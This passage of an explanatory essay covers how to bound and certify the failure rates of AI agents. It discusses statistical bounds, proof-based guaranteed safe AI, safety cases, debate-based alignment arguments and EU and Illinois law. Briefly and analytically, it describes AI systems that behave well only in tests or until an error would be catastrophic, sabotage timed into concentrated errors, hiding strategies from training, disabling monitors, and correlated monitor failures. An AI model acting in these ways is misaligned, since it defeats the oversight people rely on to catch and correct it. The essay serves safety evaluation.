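With ten numbers and a million tasks, this is about 530,000 requests, ignoring constant factors. At five minutes each, answering them would take one engineer about 22 years. The bound on the extra risk shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}\log T$, which is about 7 after a million tasks, well above the maximum possible probability of 1. It falls below 1% only after more than $10^{95}$ tasks. The theorems show that safe learning is possible in principle, but they don't give a usable certificate for a system whose tasks are as varied as bug reports.

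Local generalization can also fail in software, where a command that deletes temporary files and one that deletes the whole disk may differ by a single space. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good measure of similarity would place such cases far apart, and that the agent only needs to detect unfamiliar tasks, not understand them fully. They acknowledge that even detection is difficult.

### Proofs about a model of the world

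Dalrymple and colleagues' *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an approach that needs a world model, a *safety specification* that defines acceptable outcomes mathematically, and a *verifier* that checks that the system meets the specification in the model. The approach avoids both sampling and trial and error, and its guarantee doesn't depend on how often each task arises, provided that the model covers the task.

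The uncertainty is now about whether the model matches the world. If the proof limits the chance of harm to $p$ when the model is right, and the model has a chance $m$ of missing something important, the total chance of harm is at most $p+m$. With a proven limit of one in a million and a 1% chance of a serious omission, this upper bound is about 1%. A better proof reduces only $p$. To estimate $m$, we have to compare the model with observations, which raises the same questions about future conditions as before.

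Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argued in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules from which to derive such proofs, and that even with the rules, we could rarely measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Some specifications are also hard to write. "The agent never deletes the customer database" is fairly easy to define, but nobody knows how to define "the agent never manipulates its users" in a form that a computer can check.

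One reply is that a model doesn't have to predict everything. In the earlier example of the forgotten backup script, the model could treat any action within a script's access rights as possible. If neither the agent nor any script it can trigger has the right to delete the database, the proof works without a description of the scripts. The proof also covers an agent that behaves well only in tests, because it holds for every sequence of commands.

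This makes the missing part of the model smaller but doesn't remove it. The proof still assumes that the computer enforces access rights, and hardware can break that assumption. Repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change bits in neighbouring rows, and security researchers have used this to gain access that the software should have denied. A company can also check at run time whether the world behaves as the model predicts and switch to a safe fallback if it doesn't, but irreversible damage may happen before anyone detects the mismatch.

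AI systems became much better at writing machine-checked proofs during 2025 and 2026, which weakens the objection that such proofs take too much expert labour. But a proof checker only confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so describing the world correctly and defining harm are now a larger share of the problem.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, and other researchers suggested a "Scientist AI" that would handle uncertainty about the model by considering many possible explanations of the data instead of relying on one. It could also block another system's actions if they seemed too likely to cause harm. The betting argument shows how such a guarantee could work. Suppose we give each candidate model an initial probability and update it as data arrive. If the true model is among the candidates, there is at most a 1% chance that its probability will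 ever fall below a hundredth of its initial value. So if a guard blocks every action that is dangerous according to any model still above that threshold, there is at least a 99% chance that the true model will always be among those it uses.

This guarantee doesn't require i.i.d. data, but the true model has to be on the list. A longer list makes that more plausible, but it also contains more false models that can block harmless actions.

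### Irreversible errors and low stakes

*Solomonoff induction*, an idealised prediction method that no computer can fully carry out, considers every possible computer program as a hypothesis. A program $K$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-K}$ and loses it when it makes a wrong prediction. The method has a strong limit on its errors even though it doesn't assume that the data are i.i.d.

For example, suppose the data are a sequence of yes-or-no answers that some program of length $K$ predicts perfectly, and we always choose the answer with the most weight. Each time we are wrong, we can rule out programs that hold at least half the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below the true program's weight of $2^{-K}$, so we make at most $K$ errors, however long the sequence is. If the true program has 1,000 bits, we are wrong on at most 0.1% of a million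 predictions and 0.01% of ten million.

But the limit doesn't control which predictions are wrong. Suppose another program is ten bits shorter than the true one and gives the same answers until a wrong answer would be catastrophic. It starts with about a thousand times the true program's weight, and earlier data can't change that ratio because both programs have been right every time. The shorter program can therefore cause an irreversible error, which is only one of the 1,000 errors the theorem allows. Dropping the i.i.d. assumption removes distribution shift from the mathematics, but a system can still behave well until an error would have serious consequences and then fail.

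The size of the worst error determines whether such a guarantee is good enough. If a system makes at most 1,000 errors in a million tasks and no error costs more than \$100, the total damage is at most \$100,000, or 10 cents per task. If one error can cost \$10 million, the total damage under the same guarantee could reach \$10 billion.

In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the favourable case as *low-stakes*. In a low-stakes situation, any small number of decisions matters little, so we care only about average performance over periods much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This also means that errors must not prevent their own correction, for example by disabling the monitor.

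Guarantees about averages are then enough, as long as they cover the tasks in use. When the coding agent's failure rate rose from 2% to 4% in the earlier drift example, the alarm took 12 days to go off, and the agent failed about 2,400 extra times in that period. If no failure can cost more than \$50, the delay costs at most \$120,000, and the company can repair the agent and carry on.

A company can sometimes create these conditions. With hourly backups, deleting a database loses an hour of work instead of years of records, provided the agent can't delete the backups too. A low average failure rate doesn't establish that the backups are safe, because a single failure could delete them. The company needs a guarantee that covers every sequence of commands, such as a proof about access rights. It can then use statistical limits for the failures it knows how to reverse. But backups can't undo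 a leak of customer data. An agent that can read such data and send messages outside the company is in a high-stakes situation, even if it almost never fails.

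## Forms of certificate that can be stated truthfully

The company still has to tell customers how often the coding agent fails, whatever backups it keeps. A certificate is *truthful* if it lists every assumption behind the failure rate, and if someone can check each assumption or monitor whether it still holds. A truthful certificate can still be wrong, because a procedure with 99% confidence gives a false limit up to 1% of the time. If nobody can check or monitor an assumption, the company should make a narrower claim that doesn't need it.

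### What a certificate has to specify

A truthful certificate has to specify the version of the system, the source of the tasks, the quantity it bounds, the confidence level, how much distribution shift it allows, which adversaries it covers, when it expires, and what would lead the company to withdraw it. Lamb and colleagues' certificates for judge models already specify several of these, but published safety arguments often don't.

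Google DeepMind, for example, argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, could not tell whether the argument was about the model alone or also about its tools, memory and guardrails. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" either, so the reviewers used their own definition: losses above \$1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also wanted to know what observations would invalidate the argument, because it depends on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to improve.

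Small omissions can also mislead. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of a monitoring system. Readers of the first version could have concluded that the whole system had withstood the red-teaming.

Here is a full certificate for the coding agent, with some invented details:

| Item | What the company states | How someone can check it |
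|---|---|---|
| System version | Release 12, with the tested model, prompt and tools, and an empty memory at the start of each task | Compare digital fingerprints of the components |
| Task source | 200 reports drawn at random from all 10,000 that customers filed last year, including deleted ones | Repeat the draw from the recorded random seed |
| Quantity bounded | The share of reports on which the agent's fix fails, with every report counting equally | Have other experts recheck some of the fixes |
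| Confidence | No failures, so at most 2.3%, by a method that gives a false limit at most 1% of the time | Compare the test with a plan registered beforehand |
| Allowed shift | Up to 5.6% in use, if at most 1% of reports are of a new kind, no other report is more than twice as likely as before, and the agent works as it did in the test | Check random samples of finished work |
| Adversary considered | None: the limit doesn't cover people who write or choose reports to make the agent fail | Look for accounts that submit unusual numbers of similar reports |
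| Expiry | Three months after the test, or at the next release if that is sooner | Compare the date and release number |
| Withdrawal | The company checks 100 random finished tasks a day and withdraws the certificate if there is strong evidence of a failure rate above 5.6% | Audit the daily draw and its results |

The assumption about shift is the hardest to check because the company can't measure shift directly. It can only watch for a failure rate above 5.6%. If the agent fails twice that often from the start, the betting method described earlier needs about 200 checked tasks, or two days, to detect it. But if the rate is 6%, the method needs about 31,000, so the certificate will probably expire first.

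Checks on finished work can support a second certificate that needs far fewer assumptions. Suppose the agent handles 300,000 tasks in a month, and an auditor then picks 200 of them at random and finds no failures. The auditor can say with 99% confidence that at most 2.3% of that month's tasks, or about 6,800, went wrong.

An auditor can bound the failure rate among tasks an agent has already completed, at a stated confidence level, by checking a random sample of them. The bound holds even if customers changed what they asked for, the tasks were not independent or attackers wrote some of them, because all the randomness comes from the auditor's draw. The auditor chooses which tasks to check only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't work more carefully on those than on the others. The bound needs only a complete record, an honest draw and checks that catch every failure. It covers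 only past tasks, so it can't protect a customer whose database the agent has already deleted.

### Five tempting claims

The certificate counts failures but doesn't measure the damage they do, so it doesn't support the statement "the agent is safe." Ruling out a disaster requires other evidence, such as a proof about access rights.

It also doesn't follow that the agent fails 2.3% of the time, since 2.3% is an upper limit and an agent that never fails would get the same figure. Someone who started out thinking all failure rates were equally likely would now expect a rate of about 0.5%.

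*It withstands attackers.* The company tested the agent on ordinary reports, so the results provide almost no evidence about this.

For future reports, the company can state a limit of 5.6%, and only under its assumptions about distribution shift. This limit applies to the probability of failure, so the share of reports that go wrong in a particular month can exceed it by chance. The company therefore can't truthfully state that at most 2.3% of next month's reports will go wrong.

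*An agent that failed on 5% of last year's reports would almost certainly have failed the test.* This claim does follow, because such an agent would get through 200 tests without a failure about once in 28,500 attempts. It may also be the most useful of the five claims for a buyer who mainly wants to avoid a bad product.

### A 2026 proposal for regulators

Someone must still decide how high a failure rate is acceptable. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose separating that decision from the measurement. A public authority first announces a maximum failure probability and the domain of inputs to which it applies. The developer then tests the system and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate. The system passes only if this limit is no higher than the authority's maximum. The developer has to test again after a major update or a change of domain.

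The coding agent would pass if the authority allowed a failure rate of 3%, but if the limit were 1%, the company would need at least 459 tests without a failure.

Levy and Perl use a different test for neural networks that classify inputs. One tool, RoMA, makes many slightly disturbed copies of an input and records the network's confidence in its strongest wrong answer on each. It fits a normal curve to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate how often a disturbance would cause an error. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for chance.

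Their example is a car's emergency braking system. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among three kinds of disturbance: glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. Each counts in proportion to how often it occurs. They don't report a measured failure rate for any braking system.

To show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in a billion per image, Hoeffding's inequality requires about $2.3\times10^{18}$ images, even if the network handles every one correctly. Testing them at a million images a second would take about 73,000 years. The exact binomial method would require 4.6 billion independent tests without a failure.

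The normal curve is a further problem. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, while the largest of 1,000 samples is usually only a little over three away, so the samples can't be used to check whether the curve fits that far out. In one comparison on a language model, RoMA estimated that 94.44% of disturbances were harmless, when the true figure was 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion.

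The test also uses only images that the network classified correctly before the disturbance, so it doesn't count any pedestrians the braking system misses in perfect conditions.

Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks, inputs outside the declared domain, fairness and explainability. They leave general-purpose models as an open problem. A language model's confidence values often don't follow a normal curve, and when they don't, the formal guarantee is lost. The first stage of the proposal is more useful than the second. An authority could set a maximum failure rate for a narrow job such as fixing bugs, and the developer could use the exact binomial method to show that its system meets it.

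### Safety cases

The acceptable rate of catastrophes is usually too low to establish by sampling, so developers have to combine test results with other arguments. In a *safety case*, developers set out their reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to advanced AI. Developers have to show that the probability of a catastrophe is below a threshold, such as 0.1%, over a fixed period of use called the *deployment window*. If the system handles a million tasks in that window and each is equally risky, this allows one catastrophe per billion tasks. Showing this by testing alone would again take about 4.6 billion tests without a catastrophe.

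Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument for staying below the threshold:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Control measures would stop it.
- It could cause one but wouldn't.
- Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

An inability argument doesn't need a representative sample of ordinary tasks. Developers test the system on *proxy tasks*, such as questions about making biological weapons, and try to train it to do them. If it still fails, they infer that it can't do the dangerous task itself. In place of a task distribution, the argument relies on the assumption that the developers' red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as real attackers would be. Developers have to support this assumption with evidence about attackers' skills and resources.

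An argument that the system wouldn't cause harm depends more heavily on the task distribution, because the system's good behaviour in tests has to continue in use. Clymer and colleagues warn that it might not, because the tests could miss rare inputs or differ from real use. They suggest widening a system's use gradually, so that developers can see isolated failures becoming more common before they are frequent enough to coincide, and adding redundancy, so that one failure isn't enough to cause a catastrophe.

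Suppose two monitors watch an agent, and each of the three systems fails on 1% of tasks. If their failures are independent, all three fail together on one task in a million. But if a confusing feature appears in 0.1% of tasks and makes all three fail, they fail together on at least one task in a thousand. Developers therefore have to list everything that could cause simultaneous failures, such as similar training data or AI systems that wait for the same opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether such a list is complete.

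Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, put a failure rate at the centre of their argument. Their imagined system does AI research in an offline data centre. During training, two AI systems debate whether an answer is correct, a simulated human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The argument has four steps:

1. Training has made the system good at debating.
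2. A system that is good at this game gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the share of errors below a limit $\varepsilon$.
4. The system can't do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The second step depends on the task distribution because the share of errors varies with the questions the system gets. The third step is meant to deal with drift. The company keeps training the system on its real work, with a debate about every answer and action, instead of assuming that future tasks will resemble old ones. This can keep the error rate low only if retraining is fast enough and the judge is right often enough.

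In the fourth step, Buhl and colleagues assume that sabotaging a research project takes several bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, makes errors on 0.1% of them, and needs ten errors in one run to succeed. If the errors are independent, its chance of success is about one in nine million per run. An agent that makes ten errors in every tenth run and none in the others has the same average error rate but succeeds in every tenth run. To make coordination harder, the company resets the data centre after each run, which in their example lasts 12 hours.

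Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument isn't strong with current techniques. A major gap is that nobody knows how to show that a system has explored its best debating strategies during training. The system might avoid some strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them.

Developers have since published similar arguments about real models, often stating their conclusions in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates one form of severe hidden misalignment as "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. The report lists evaluation awareness among the limitations. Wording such as "very unlikely" avoids false precision but makes it hard to say what evidence would contradict the claim.

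Real use can supply some of the missing evidence. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence about ordinary tasks, because it comes from the real task distribution, but much weaker evidence about rare opportunities to do serious damage, few of which may have come up.

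Someone outside the company also has to be able to check the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's report. Reviewers who have only a company's report can find gaps in the reasoning but can't verify the test records. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review, although it removed nothing.

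Good reviewers can find errors that better sampling would miss. In its argument about Gemini, DeepMind assumed that an AI system would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues gave two counterexamples involving ordinary mistakes. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than \$460 million after its faulty code sent millions of orders in 45 minutes. Testing the model's stealth on more tasks would not have revealed the flaw in DeepMind's assumption.

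### The case against a number

Some safety engineers think that AI developers rely too much on tests of the finished product. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI systems with aircraft, which engineers make safe through their decisions at every stage of development. Test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence that an aircraft is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

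Their criticism is about safety cases for AI, but a similar objection applies more strongly to a single percentage for a general-purpose model. Such a model has no natural source of tasks, and its failure rate depends on the mix of tasks, as the coding agent's did with web and database bugs. A developer can therefore get a better figure by including more easy tasks. Readers may remember the figure and forget the mix, and then rely on the model for medical questions after a test that consisted mostly of emails, when they might have been more careful without a figure.

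Aviation partly supports this objection. Levy and Perl take their limit of one failure in a billion hours from aviation, but the industry doesn't establish that rate by running software for billions of hours. Its standards require developers to document and trace how they specified, wrote and checked the software.

The best reply is that developers of neural networks have less evidence of this kind, because they can't read a model's parameters the way engineers read a program's code, so they have to rely more on tests. A numerical test can also expose a bad product even when its developers have documented their work carefully.

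The sceptics are right to object to a single figure for a general-purpose model, but their objection doesn't apply to a certificate for one version of an agent, one job and one task source. The developer of a general-purpose model could publish a separate limit for each use instead of an overall one. Feakins and colleagues don't reject testing, and such limits could form part of the broader safety cases they recommend.

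### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes fairly close to requiring a numerical test. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance to suit the system's *intended purpose*, the use they designed it for. Providers must also assess the risks of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. Article 15 requires them to state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

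The intended purpose supplies part of the task source, and foreseeable misuse covers some kinds of shift and some adversaries. But both describe which uses matter, not how common each one is, so they don't define a task distribution. The Act also doesn't set a maximum failure rate or require an upper confidence limit on the failure rate. A provider could test a system on 20 cases, find no failures and declare 100% accuracy, although the 99% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be 21%. Levy and Perl point out that Articles 9 and 15 don't specify what form the evidence must take.

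The Act's high-risk areas include employment and law enforcement, so an agent that only fixes ordinary software bugs would probably fall outside them. General-purpose models have separate obligations.

Illinois passed a law in 2026, SB 315, that requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From 2028, they must also hire "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" every year (DLA Piper, 2026). DLA Piper, a law firm, describes California's and New York's laws as very similar apart from the audits. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

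An auditor can therefore find that a company followed its framework without learning how often its model fails. LegiScan's summary of the law, *IL SB0315* (2026), includes duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports, undergo audits and report critical safety incidents, but no duty to prove an upper limit on a failure rate. A company could put such a limit in its own framework for the auditor to check. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

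So neither the EU Act nor, going by that summary, the Illinois law requires a certificate like the coding agent's. An auditor could still use the same arithmetic to check a company's procedures. Suppose a framework requires a security review before every internal release, and the company made 5,000 releases in a year. If the auditor picks 200 at random and finds that all of them had a review, the auditor can say with 99% confidence that at most 2.3% of the year's releases lacked one.
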